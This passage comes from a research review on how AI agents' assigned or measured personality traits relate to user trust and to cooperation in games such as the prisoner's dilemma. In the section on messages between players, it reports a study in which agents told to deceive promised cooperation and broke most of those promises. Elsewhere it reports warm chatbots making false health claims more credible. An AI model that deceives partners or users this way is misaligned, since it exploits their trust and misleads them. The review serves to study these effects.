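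Users may also overlook a trait that is obvious to someone comparing two versions. Mathur and colleagues asked a separate group to pick the more agreeable of two explanations, and the group chose correctly 97% of the time. A customer who meets only one support agent has no rude version to compare it with. In the screenshot study, participants saw all three levels of a trait one after another, which may have exaggerated the differences.

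The four experiments also measured users' trust only within a single session, although Byeon and colleagues describe trust as something that develops as a source repeatedly proves reliable. A customer who has used a support agent for a year knows whether the promised refunds arrived, and that record could easily affect their trust more than the agent's manner does.

Users' preferences for an agent's personality can change with use. Byeon and colleagues cite a study by Völkel and colleagues in which users of a healthcare chatbot preferred an extraverted version after repeated use. Mathur and colleagues cite work by Shahid and colleagues in which older adults preferred different personalities in brief laboratory sessions than in longer use at home. Both studies concern preference, so they don't show how trust would change, but they are a reason not to assume that first impressions last.

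### Simulated users and real ones

Following real customers for months is expensive, so a company might try to simulate them. Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* by comparing 2,000 simulated conversations, in which GPT-4o played both the agent and the user, with conversations between AI agents and 290 real people.

The agent's goals partly conflicted with the user's. In two scenarios, the agent was a hiring manager negotiating a salary and start date. In the other three, it had a reason to hide something, for example as a salesperson who knew that a product might not suit the customer.

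The personality traits in this study, extraversion and agreeableness, belonged to the users. The researchers separately varied five attributes of the agent: warmth, expertise, adaptability, ability to infer what the user was thinking, and transparency (occasionally showing the user its reasoning). In the simulated job negotiations, the users' personalities had the strongest effects. Among real people, the agent's attributes mattered more, and transparency mattered most. A company relying on simulations could therefore tailor its agent to different personalities when real customers would care more about seeing the agent's reasoning.

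In both negotiations and in two of the three scenarios with hidden information, people rated the agent as less truthful when they could see its reasoning. In the sales scenario, users rated the agent that showed its reasoning as less truthful, but an AI rater judged it more truthful. Users who see an agent considering whether to mislead them have good reason to trust it less, so their lower ratings may have been better calibrated. Warmth also reduced perceived truthfulness in a scenario where the agent was concealing its professional interests.

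The finding about personality is tentative. Only 25 of the 290 people scored low on agreeableness, which left little chance of detecting its effects. About 12 people took part in each combination of the five scenarios and five versions of the agent, and the analysis method does not test whether individual effects are statistically significant. The researchers also did not vary the agent's Big Five traits, so they can't tell whether an agent's transparency matters more than its personality.

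### Trust in wrong answers

An agent's conversational manner can also make people trust false information. In Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify*, 477 participants who thought they were helping to test a new health assistant each sent a chatbot one question from a prepared list (described in McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, Penn State University). The chatbot gave false answers, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer, in either a more or a less conversational style. Participants found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

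The researchers also varied how easily participants could check the answer. Some had no way to check it, some saw only a small warning icon, some could click a button to check the information, and some had to click one before continuing. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to click did. People who choose to check may be more sceptical to begin with, so the compulsory button is a fairer test of whether checking itself reduces trust.

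Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied people who used a chatbot to search for information and had access to fact-checking tools. The chatbot's warmth made them more likely to agree with its incorrect answers. Whether they checked an answer depended on the user; some people always checked and others never did. A company therefore can't rely on a checking tool to protect every customer from a persuasive mistake.

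Training a model to be warmer can also make its answers less accurate, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) reported in *Nature*. In the invented example of the plain and warm agents, suppose warmth training also reduced the number of right answers from 80 to 70 out of 100. If users still accepted 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, they would accept just over 90 of the warm agent's answers, compared with 74 of the plain agent's. But they would make about 72 good decisions instead of 82.

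The manager could not detect this loss from an agreeableness score or a trust rating. Before releasing the support agent, the manager could ask testers to handle cases in which it sometimes misstates the refund policy, and count how often the testers accept the mistake.

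## Whether an agent's traits predict how the agent itself cooperates

Trusting an agent is a good idea only if it treats its partner fairly, even when a selfish choice would earn it more. Researchers mostly test this with games, because they can set the exact reward for each choice.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. These are the usual payoffs in points:

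| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A earns more by defecting whether B cooperates (5 points instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, but they each earn only 1 point if both defect, compared with 3 if both cooperate.

In the repeated version, the same players meet for several rounds and can punish each other. One well-known strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns 30 points and always defecting earns 14. But if the players know which round is the last, they can defect in it without being punished.

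A player's cooperation rate, the share of rounds in which it cooperates, depends on the opponent as well as the player. In a ten-round game, tit-for-tat cooperates in every round with an opponent that always cooperates, in about 55% of rounds with one that chooses at random, and in one round with one that always defects. Comparing two agents' rates is therefore fair only if they faced the same opponents.

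### Telling models how agreeable they are

*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* measured the Big Five scores of GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5, then had them play this game. Each model played 100 ten-round games against each of five opponents with fixed strategies. One opponent played tit-for-tat, one always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random, and one cooperated until the first defection and then always defected.

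All three models cooperated more when the researchers added the model's own trait scores to a prompt that had contained only the rules. For GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, the increase was clear only against two opponents, one that always defected and one that defected at random, so these models earned less. With the scores added, GPT-5 cooperated almost all the time with the other three opponents, but its cooperation with these two rose only slightly.

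In the last experiment, the researchers changed one trait score at a time to 1 or 5. Agreeableness had by far the most consistent effect. When it was set to 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, even with the opponent that always cooperated. When it was set to 5, GPT-4o cooperated so much with the two uncooperative opponents that it earned less than with any other profile. GPT-5 was again harder to exploit. The other traits had smaller effects, and not always in the expected direction. For example, GPT-4o cooperated slightly less when the prompt set its conscientiousness to 5.

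### Steering, simulated crowds and human partners

Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, changed the traits of a small open model, Mistral-Nemo, by steering its internal activity. Without steering, the model typically never cooperated with an opponent that always defected, but when steered towards agreeableness, it cooperated in 44% of rounds. It also retaliated against only a quarter of a random opponent's defections, instead of all of them.

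When the players could announce their moves, the unsteered model made a different move from the one it announced 70% of the time. Steering it toward agreeableness cut this to between 0 and 10%, depending on the opponent. A pair of agreeable agents received 60% less punishment than a pair of unsteered ones. However, agreeable and conscientious agents did worst individually, because less agreeable partners took advantage of them.

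Both experiments pushed traits to extremes, but *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) used a more ordinary range. The study simulated 100 agents, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, that moved around a plane and played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Each agent's prompt listed five random trait scores between 0 and 1, mostly near the human average of 0.5. Agreeableness correlated with the cooperation rate at .55 and neuroticism at −.23. Assigned agreeableness thus accounted for about 30% of the variation in cooperation between agents.

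Assigned traits also make a difference when the partner is human. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Words or Deeds?*, analysed games between 42 students and five GPT-4o agents, each instructed to be extremely high in one trait. The agreeable agent cooperated in 89.3% of rounds, the conscientious one in 81.3%, the open one in 78.2%, the extraverted one in 72.2% and the neurotic one in 67.5%. The students did not treat all five alike, so the agents' responses to the students' play may explain part of these differences.

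### The human comparison

Agreeable people also tend to cooperate more and to be easier to exploit, according to a 2020 meta-analysis by Thielmann and colleagues. Kagel and McGee (2014) found that agreeableness predicted cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, particularly in the early rounds. But in an experiment by Lönnqvist and colleagues, described in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026), the traits that predicted cooperation were low neuroticism and high openness, and they did so only when people played for real money.

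The models' points are worth nothing, so the fairest human comparison is a game without real stakes. In such a game, Lönnqvist and colleagues found that personality did not predict how people played. An assigned trait that reduces a model's cooperation rate to zero has a much stronger effect than any in these human studies. Unlike the models, which were assigned traits, people filled in a questionnaire and then played without being told to act in keeping with their scores.

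### Whether an assigned trait is just an instruction

The preprint of *Effects of personality steering* includes the prompt, which turned each score into a description that was close to an order. A model with an agreeableness score of 5 was told it was "highly cooperative and trusting", and one with a score of 1 was told it was "highly competitive and skeptical" and put self-interest first. The two moves in the game were called "Cooperate" and "Defect".

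The descriptions of the other four traits don't mention cooperation or self-interest. A model that only matched the description to the names of the moves would therefore produce the main finding, that agreeableness has a large effect and everything else has small effects.

The experiment in which models received their own scores strengthens the objection. A model that scored 4.27 on agreeableness read that it was "generally cooperative and trusting". Cooperation rose in all three models, so the extra cooperation came from the text. If the score had described a tendency that was already guiding the model's play, stating it should have changed little.

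The researchers accept that the models have not taken on personalities like those of people, but they argue that following the prompt cannot fully explain the results. They say a model that merely associated agreeableness with cooperation would cooperate with everyone, whereas these models adjusted to their opponents. This argument isn't convincing, because a person following an instruction to be cooperative would also stop cooperating with someone who defected every time. And with an agreeableness score of 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 didn't adjust but defected against everyone, although the prompt told them to earn as many points as possible and defecting against tit-for-tat got them less than half the points they could have earned.

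Assigned traits have much less effect when their wording does not point to one of the options. Han and colleagues' agreeable personas barely changed how much models deferred to a user's opinion. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, found both a large effect and almost no effect in the same game. They assigned five levels of selfishness to 17 open models and had them divide €40. A proposer chose between an equal split and keeping €32, and a responder chose between accepting €8 and leaving both players with nothing.

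As the assigned selfishness rose from lowest to highest, the share of proposers offering an equal split fell from 91% to 17%. Responders accepted an €8 offer about 80% of the time at every level, although their explanations used different language about fairness. An agent told to pursue its own interests should clearly keep €32, but it is less clear what a fair-minded responder should do, since rejecting the offer punishes unfairness but also leaves both players with nothing. The results fit a model that follows its instruction when the instruction clearly favours one option.

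The other methods only partly avoid the objection. Ong and colleagues did not describe the agent's personality in their games, but their steering directions, like persona vectors, came from prompts written to bring out each trait. The agreeableness direction may therefore work much like an instruction to cooperate. Hishiki and colleagues gave the model trait scores without describing what an agreeable agent does, but the model has learned what the word "agreeableness" means. Zhang and colleagues explicitly instructed their agents to show their trait in their decisions.

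As a control, researchers could replace the whole personality profile with the sentence "You are cooperative" and see whether the model plays differently. If it doesn't, the profile adds nothing beyond that sentence. They could also describe an agreeable character through details unrelated to the game, such as being patient with slow walkers, and give the moves neutral names such as J and F.

A developer who wants a cooperative agent may not care whether the cooperation comes from a trait or an instruction, as long as it lasts. The distinction matters a great deal to a manager comparing models by their questionnaire scores, because those scores describe models without an assigned trait.

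### Default scores and default play

The manager needs a study without personas. Researchers would measure each model's traits in one set of conversations, have it play a cooperation game in another, and correlate trait scores with cooperation rates across many models. Contreras compared 25 models' self-reports with their behaviour in this way, but looked at how they answered everyday requests, not how they cooperated.

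AI models differ widely in how often they cooperate, so there are differences that their traits could predict. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models without personas in 38 games, using neutral letters for the moves. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Human players cooperate about 37% of the time on average in a single-round prisoner's dilemma.

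The opponents were not the same for every model, since nine leading models played only against fixed strategies while the other 16 also played each other. How a model responds to its opponent's last move is a fairer comparison:

| Model | Cooperates after the opponent cooperated | Cooperates after the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
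| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Their opponents thus don't fully explain the difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano. The models' behavior follows if–then patterns, including in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round 10, when nobody could punish it for defecting. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until round 9 and never in round 10. A company whose agent deals repeatedly with the same supplier might see no difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro until the contract was about to end.

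In *Effects of personality steering*, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 had almost identical default agreeableness scores but played differently when the prompt contained no personality information. GPT-3.5-turbo cooperated the most with the two uncooperative opponents, and GPT-5 often defected in the last round. Questionnaire scores this similar are unlikely to predict such large differences in behavior, although three models are too few to rule out a relationship.

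To be useful to the manager, a score would also have to predict cooperation better than the developer's name does. Affonso found that the developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than a model's size, reasoning ability or generation. Even so, the developer's name doesn't reliably predict how cooperative the next release will be. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash.

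A model's default behavior can also persist when it is assigned a personality. Leon and colleagues gave four small open models 20 life stories, from a trusting student to a charming man who thinks only of profit, and had them play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4.1 mini. Two of the models, Phi-4 and Ministral 3, cooperated in every round of most games. The two Gemma models varied much more. The difference between models is clear, but the results for particular characters are weak evidence because each model played each character only once at each of two temperatures.

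### What else changes an agent's play

The opponent's strategy usually affects an agent's cooperation more than the personality in its prompt does. *Effects of personality steering* had models play with and without their own personality scores in the prompt. Based on its test statistics, the opponent's strategy accounted for 53% of the variance in cooperation in GPT-3.5-turbo, 86% in GPT-4o and 79% in GPT-5, while adding the scores accounted for between 2% and 5%. The opponents ranged from constant cooperation to constant defection, the widest possible range, so strategy would account for less of the variance with a more ordinary set of opponents.

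What an agent remembers about its opponents also matters. Hishiki and colleagues varied how many past encounters with each neighbour the prompt listed, and ran the simulation with and without assigned personalities:

| Encounters listed | Cooperation with personalities | Cooperation without personalities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| 1 | 26.0% | 83.4% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 50.9% |

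With a longer record, the agents' explanations focused more on past defections. Cooperation fell further when the agents were given personalities, and Hishiki and colleagues think this was because a few disagreeable or neurotic agents spread distrust. The agents may instead have been more cooperative than average by default, and become less so when given a typical profile, with scores near the human average. Giving every agent the same average profile would show which explanation is right.

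Messages between players can strengthen whatever tendency the prompt has assigned. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had Gemma 3 agents play 30 rounds in which one move in ten flipped by accident. When agents with no hidden motive could explain themselves, their chance of returning to cooperation after both sides had defected rose from 9% to 22%.

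Agents instructed to deceive used the same messages to promise cooperation, and broke 84% of those promises. Raters who read only the messages could easily have judged these agents cooperative, so ratings of cooperativeness have to take the agents' moves into account too. In a four-player game where everyone shared the benefits of cooperation, one deceptive agent playing with three benevolent ones earned 7.13 points per round with messages and 3.76 without.

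The effect of messages also depends on the language. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) ran the prisoner's dilemma in English, Arabic and Vietnamese with agents instructed to be cooperative or selfish. They measured cooperation by the two players' total penalty, which is lower when both cooperate. When agents could exchange messages, Llama 4 Maverick's penalties fell in Arabic and in most of the English games but rose in Vietnamese. GPT-4o's penalties generally rose slightly in all three languages.

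The total penalty is an imperfect measure, because in one of the three sets of payoffs two cooperators receive the same total as a cooperator and a defector. Proverbio and colleagues, as summarised by Leon and colleagues, found more cooperation in English than in Arabic or Mandarin. But Llama 4 Maverick's penalties were lowest in Vietnamese, so a company can't assume that an agent will always cooperate more, or always less, in English than in other languages.

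## Whether people cooperate more with agents that show certain traits

When a support agent sends a replacement for a faulty kettle, it relies on the customer to post the old one back as agreed, but the customer could keep both. Researchers have tested whether an agent's personality affects choices like this by assigning agents different traits and having people play games or work on a shared task with them.

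### Five personalities in one game

Zhang and colleagues also examined how often the 42 students in their games cooperated with the five agents. Every student met the agents in random order, played six rounds with each, and could talk with the agent before every decision. The dataset is called Personality-1260, after the total number of rounds. Unlike in the usual prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a defector earned no less than defecting against one.

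| Agent's assigned trait | Agent cooperated | Students cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 89.3% | 72.2% |
| Neuroticism | 67.5% | 65.1% |
| Extraversion | 72.2% | 56.0% |
| Openness and conscientiousness (average) | 79.8% | about 65% |

Students cooperated 16 percentage points more with the agreeable agent than with the extraverted one (95% confidence interval 7 to 26 points). They also kept their word more often with the agreeable agent, 82.4% of the time compared with 68.1%. Nearly all of their promises were to cooperate, so breaking one usually meant defecting.

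No other pair of agents differed clearly on either measure. The 16-point gap is the largest of ten between pairs of agents, so chance has probably exaggerated it. Comparing the agreeable agent with the average of the other four is fairer and gives a gap of about 10 points.

Zhang and colleagues gave eight open models the full record of earlier decisions and conversations, and asked them to forecast each choice in the students' last four games. The models predicted cooperation rates of 64.5% with the agreeable agent and 63.1% with the extraverted one, while the actual rates were 70.6% and 54.5%. The average forecast was close to the actual average, but the models predicted a gap of only 1.4 percentage points between the agents, when the actual gap was 16.1. A developer who wanted to choose a persona without recruiting participants would need forecasts that captured this difference.

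### Separating an agent's words from its moves

The persona prompts changed what the agents did as well as how they talked. The agreeable agent cooperated 17 percentage points more often than the extraverted one, about the same as the gap in students' cooperation with the two agents. Students who ignored the conversation and copied the agent's last move would have produced a similar gap.

Students cooperated 9 points more with the neurotic agent than with the extraverted one, even though the neurotic agent cooperated less. This is some evidence that an agent's moves do not fully explain how much people cooperate with it. However, the difference could be due to chance, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of an agent's moves from that of its traits.

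To separate them, researchers would have to combine each agent's manner of talking with the other's way of playing. In this table, the figures of 72% and 56% are the real results, rounded, and the other two are invented:

| | Plays like the agreeable agent | Plays like the extraverted agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Talks like the agreeable agent** | 72% | 60% |
| **Talks like the extraverted agent** | 68% | 56% |

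With these figures, the agent's play changes people's cooperation by 12 points and its talk changes it by 4. Personality-1260 is also compatible with the opposite result, 12 points for talk and 4 for play, which would follow from swapping the two invented figures.

A 2011 experiment on emotion by de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, which Zhang and colleagues cite, is a model for this design. The agents used the same decision strategy but displayed different emotions, and the displays changed how much people cooperated.

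de Melo and Terada (2020), in *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, varied both strategy and emotion. They had 321 people play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a computer program with an animated face. Half of the participants faced a generous strategy, which always cooperated after the participant had cooperated and sometimes forgave a defection. The rest faced an extortionate strategy, which began by defecting and cooperated only 69% of the time even after both sides had cooperated.

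Within each group, the face followed one of two patterns. The cooperative face showed joy when both sides cooperated and regret after the program exploited the participant. The competitive face showed the same two emotions, but swapped.

People cooperated about 31 points more with the generous strategy than with the extortionate one, and about 10 points more with the cooperative face than with the competitive one. The face made a clear difference only when the strategy was generous, although the test for whether its effect depended on the strategy fell just short of significance (*p* = .068). Participants also found the cooperative expressions less genuine when the program used the extortionate strategy. If these results carry over to customer support, a kind manner will do little to increase cooperation with an agent that treats customers badly.

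The experiment also shows why general friendliness may be the wrong thing to measure. Both faces showed joy, but the effect of that joy depended on what had just happened. People used the expressions to judge whether their partner would cooperate next, and these expectations accounted for most of the face's effect. *The Influence of Emotion Expression on Perceptions of Trustworthiness in Negotiation* (Antos, de Melo and colleagues, 2011) similarly reports that people preferred partners whose emotions fitted their actions, and that emotions had little influence when they added no useful information.

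These are displays of emotion, not personality, and de Melo and Terada told participants that their partners were human. But the method would suit language models. A program could choose every move by a fixed rule, such as tit-for-tat, while a model with an assigned personality wrote the messages. Researchers would have to control what the messages promised. If an agreeable model promised to cooperate and the program then defected, participants would be reacting to the broken promise. Telling the model the next move before it writes, or forbidding it to mention future moves, would avoid this.

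### How personality compares with other influences

Recent experiments on repeated games show how much people's cooperation changes for reasons other than personality. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) studied 234 people, most of whom played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2 and knew that it was an AI. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing, so nobody could plan to defect in the last round.

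People cooperated in 49% of rounds when they could not talk to the AI, 84% when they could chat once before each game, and 85% when they could chat before every round. The AI's first moves hardly differed across these conditions. Without chat, it cooperated in the first round of at least 98% of games, while people did so in 50–65%. When cooperation broke down without chat, the human had defected first in 99.6% of cases.

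An agent's tendency to cooperate therefore isn't enough to get people to cooperate if they don't know about it. Without chat, people learned about it partly through experience, and the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. A short conversation increased cooperation much more, starting in the first round.

Another group in the study chatted with a human partner before every round. They cooperated about 8 points less than people who chatted with the AI, but the difference was of borderline significance and was no longer clear in the last three games. The partner's identity may not be the cause, because chats could last 120 seconds with the AI but only 40 with a human, and the two groups came from different universities. The condition without chat also took place at the other university, but the difference in university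 is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points.

The result is surprising because many earlier studies found a *machine penalty*, meaning that people cooperate less with a partner they know is artificial. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) calls this a recurrent finding. *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured the penalty by changing only what participants believed about their opponents. Thirty participants played 50 rounds against each of three opponents, which they believed were a human, a rule-based program and a language model. All three were GPT-4 Turbo. Participants cooperated in 54.0% of rounds with the supposed human and about 47.6% with each of the other two.

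Jiang and colleagues may have found a penalty where the other study did not because their participants could not talk to their opponents. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2018 study by Crandall and colleagues in which even pre-programmed messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation between people and machines, to nearly the level seen between people.

The table compares these effects on how often people cooperated:

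| Comparison | Difference in percentage points | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One chat before each game vs no chat | +35 | Anwar and Georgalos |
| Generous vs extortionate strategy | +31 | de Melo and Terada |
| Agreeable vs extraverted agent | +16 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Agreeable agent vs average of the other four | +10 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Cooperative vs competitive face | +10 | de Melo and Terada |
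| AI vs human partner, with chat | +8 | Anwar and Georgalos |
| Partner labelled AI vs human, without chat | −6 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Chat before every round vs one chat | +1 | Anwar and Georgalos |

The comparison is rough because the games had different payoffs, lengths and participants, and the strategies in the second row are near opposite extremes. Still, being able to talk and how the partner played had much larger effects than the partner's label. The effect of personality falls in between, but it includes the effect of the agents' different moves, so the effect of an agreeable manner alone could be much smaller than 10 points.

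A more agreeable agent may not always gain more cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos describe a 2021 study by Karpus and colleagues in which people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a human, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Zhen Wang and others in which language model agents overcame the machine penalty, people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with humans, when they acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically. A support agent that refunds everyone might therefore get less cooperation from customers than one that is fair and expects fairness in return.

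### Warmth, competence and the choice of a partner

People can also decide whether to deal with an agent at all. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) studied this choice with 501 people, before chatbots based on language models became common. The agents in the study learned a simple video game by trial and error and did not talk with anyone.

In the game, called Coins, two players of different colours move around a small room collecting coins. Under the original rules, a player earns one point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Each player is therefore always tempted to take every coin, although both do best if each collects only their own colour.

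The researchers built four agents. Two valued the other player's points as well as their own, and two valued only their own. One agent of each kind played steadily, while the other had half of its moves replaced, which made it clumsy. Participants rated the agents' *warmth*, which in psychology means having good intentions towards others, and their *competence*, the ability to carry out those intentions. From the moves alone, they saw the agents that valued both players' points as much warmer.

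In the last of three studies, 301 people each played a round with one agent, rated it, and chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Their ratings of the agent's warmth and competence predicted this choice better than their scores in the game did. General liking may have inflated this link, as with ratings of credibility, but performance clearly wasn't all that mattered. Of the two selfish agents in the first study, participants preferred the clumsy one, perhaps because it was worse at taking their coins.

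Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026) later varied warmth and competence in an experiment, reported in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*. They gave 400 people in the United States ten tokens each. Participants could send any number to another player, the researchers tripled that number, and the other player could return some or none. Participants read a short description of this player as either a human or an AI. To vary warmth, the researchers described the player as wanting the best for the participant or for itself. To vary competence, they gave it a skill rating of 1 or 10 out of 10.

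People sent an average of 6.3 tokens to players described as wanting the best for them and 4.2 to the others. Skill made a smaller difference, with 5.6 tokens for skilled players and 4.9 for unskilled ones. Participants sent humans and AIs the same amount when the description was warm, but when it was cold they sent the AI 3.5 tokens and the human 4.9. The machine penalty may thus come partly from a suspicion that an AI has goals of its own. However, the stakes were very low, since each token was worth one penny.

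In both experiments, warmth referred to whose interests the agent served. The cold description called the other player an "opponent", and people would have good reason to send less money to an opponent who wanted to keep it. Neither experiment shows that cheerful or sympathetic wording would have the same effect. A customer may learn more about a support agent's warmth from whether it mentions a cheaper repair than from how kindly it writes.

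### Working together on a shared product

Most people who use an agent at work share its goal and have nothing to gain by defecting. Cooperation then means working well together, and researchers can measure both how the collaboration went and what it produced. *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, reports the largest experiment of this kind, which measured both.

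Researchers paired 1,258 people in the United States with GPT-4o agents to make advertisements for a real think tank. They set each agent's Big Five traits to high or low at random, independently of one another, giving 32 possible personalities. For 40 minutes, each pair shared a workspace where both could chat, rewrite the text, and choose or generate images, but only the person could submit an advertisement. Participants did not find out whether their partner was a human or an AI until the end.

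The teams produced 7,266 advertisements, and a separate group of 1,168 people rated their text, their images and how likely they themselves would be to click. Three combinations stood out for lowering the overall rating:

| Person's trait | Agent's assigned trait | Effect on quality, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Conscientiousness | −.39 |
| Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | −.29 |
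| Neuroticism | Conscientiousness | −.26 |

The largest effect is a little over half a point on the seven-point scale. The statistical model behind these figures compares people at opposite ends of a trait. Making the agent conscientious lowered quality by .39 standard deviations more for a person with the highest possible extraversion score than for one with the lowest. Most people are nearer the middle, so the difference between two typical users would be smaller.

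Ju and Aral then ran 1,152 of the advertisements on the social network X. Advertisements whose text was rated one standard deviation higher in quality had a 7.0% higher click rate. They multiply this by .39 to estimate that the worst pairing changes the click rate by about 2.7%. That figure is a projection rather than an observed difference between pairings, and it applies a result for text alone to a score that also covers images.

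The pairings had much less effect on how people felt about the collaboration. After the task, participants answered 35 questions on topics such as communication, mutual support and effort. None of the 25 combinations of a human trait and an agent trait had a statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests. The largest effects on the social side of teamwork were about .20 standard deviations, too small for the experiment to detect reliably. Participants' own traits were more clearly linked to their answers, with conscientious and agreeable people reporting better teamwork.

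A pairing can therefore lower the quality of the work without obviously changing how well the partners seem to get on. This may be because, in the chat logs from the three worst pairings, the agent questioned its partner slightly less and followed directions slightly more than an agent low in the same trait. A user might experience that as smooth cooperation while the advertisement gets worse, so a manager who surveyed only users' satisfaction could miss the problem.

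The results don't show whether people would cooperate more with certain agents when cooperating means giving something up, because nobody in the experiment could gain by not cooperating. The quality of an advertisement also only partly measures the person's cooperation, since the agent wrote and edited parts of it. For instance, conscientious agents lowered the quality of the text on average, which may reflect their own writing.

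It is also unclear how the assigned traits had such effects, because they barely changed the agents' measured language. High and low versions differed by .12 to .17 standard deviations. At .15, a randomly chosen high version would show more of the trait than a randomly chosen low version only about 54% of the time. The prompts may have changed the agents' edits more than their messages, or the language measures may have been too crude to detect the difference. The findings on specific pairings need replication with another model and task, preferably by researchers without a commercial interest, since Ju and Aral disclose that they founded a company that offers AI personalisation services.

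### Matching or complementing the user

The idea of pairing people with suitable machines predates language models, and early experiments gave conflicting results. Moon and Nass (1996) found that people were more attracted to a computer whose personality resembled their own. Isbister and Nass (2000) found that people preferred interactive characters whose personality complemented theirs. Both results concern liking, so neither shows which kind of partner people would cooperate with.

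A simple equation shows what a test of the two ideas requires:

cooperation = average + *a* × user's trait + *b* × agent's trait + *c* × user's trait × agent's trait

If each trait is +1 when high and −1 when low, the product in the last term is +1 when the user and agent match and −1 when they are opposites. A positive *c* means that matching increases cooperation, and a negative *c* means that being opposites does. To estimate *c* properly, researchers need to pair users who are high and low in the trait with both high and low agents.

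Personality-1260 has only half of this design, because every agent was extremely high in its trait. Zhang and colleagues compared each student's cooperation with one agent to that student's average over all five, so that generally cooperative students wouldn't distort the result. Students cooperated 3.0 points more with an agent for each standard deviation higher they scored on its trait. An agreeable student, for example, favoured the agreeable agent slightly more than a disagreeable student did.

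This is only weak evidence that people cooperate more with agents whose traits match their own. The confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 6.0 points, and the researchers did not correct for the other tests they ran. The students' scores also had no detectable relation to how often they kept their word. The study lacked agents low in each trait, so the data can't show whether a quiet student would cooperate more with a quiet agent.

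Ju and Aral's experiment has the full design, but participants made advertisements instead of playing a cooperation game. Some results favour matching: extraverted people produced better text with extraverted agents, and conscientious people produced better text and images with conscientious ones. But the three most harmful pairings each combined two different traits. One was extraverted people with conscientious agents, which a developer would have no reason to avoid if they only matched or complemented extraversion. Other combinations of different traits helped, such as open people with conscientious agents. Ju and Aral conclude that similarity and difference are too coarse to explain which pairings work, and that they could not have fully predicted which ones would.

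Eder and colleagues found no gain in trust from matching a chatbot's extraversion to the user's, so the evidence on trust offers developers no better rule. For now, a company would have to test each pairing on many customers in its own product. If matching raised the share of customers who returned a faulty item from 61% to 67%, the company would need about 1,000 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That 6-point difference is the same size as the one between students one standard deviation above average and those one standard deviation below in Personality-1260.
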